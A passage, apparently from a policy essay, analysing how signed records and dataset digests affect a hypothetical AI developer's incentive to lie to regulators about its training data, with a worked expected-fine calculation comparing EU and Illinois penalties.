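For the first row, an ordinary signature from the chief executive is about as good as a cryptographic one. The digest adds more, because without it Osier could reply that its answer described an earlier version of the model. A signature doesn't directly help in the last two rows.

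The last row is a particular problem for records that software signs automatically. A build platform or an enclave has no knowledge or intentions, so if Osier misled it about the data, the Commission would have to find out which people at Osier were responsible. A chief executive who was never told about the books can also truthfully sign "to the best of my knowledge". Osier could be held responsible for its automatic records if an executive had to sign a short statement listing the records' digests and confirming that the records were complete.

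The effect on Osier's incentives is easiest to see with numbers. Let $G$ be what Osier gains by lying, $F$ the fine, $d$ the chance that somebody discovers the lie, and $c$ the chance that the authority can then prove its case. Considering only the fine, lying is a bad bet for Osier if

$$d \, c \, F > G.$$

Suppose that licences for the 400,000 books would have cost €50 each, so $G$ is €20 million. Osier's annual turnover is €1 billion, so the largest possible EU fine is €30 million. If poor records leave the authority with only an even chance of proving its case ($c = 0.5$), the expected fine is at most €15 million, and lying pays even if discovery is certain. If signed records raise $c$ to 0.9, lying stops paying once $d$ exceeds about 74%.

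The signature therefore raises $c$ and the law sets $F$, but the expected fine is still small if $d$ is close to zero. In the example, a 5% chance of discovery makes it only €1.35 million. Raising $d$ takes an auditor, a rerun, a witness in the data centre or a whistleblower. The calculation leaves out copyright damages and lost customers, which could easily cost Osier more than the fine. But regulators don't always impose the maximum. The Illinois limit of $1 million for a first violation would hardly matter to a company of this size if hiding the malware result let it release a model a few months early.

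Penalties for false statements can also make developers vaguer. Osier's lawyers would rather write "web crawling" than publish a Merkle root over 17 million documents, because a court could later check the root against the files on Osier's disks, while nobody can disprove "web crawling". A law can counter this by specifying how detailed the answer must be. The EU form allows 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected its data but has no field for a 32-byte digest of the dataset.
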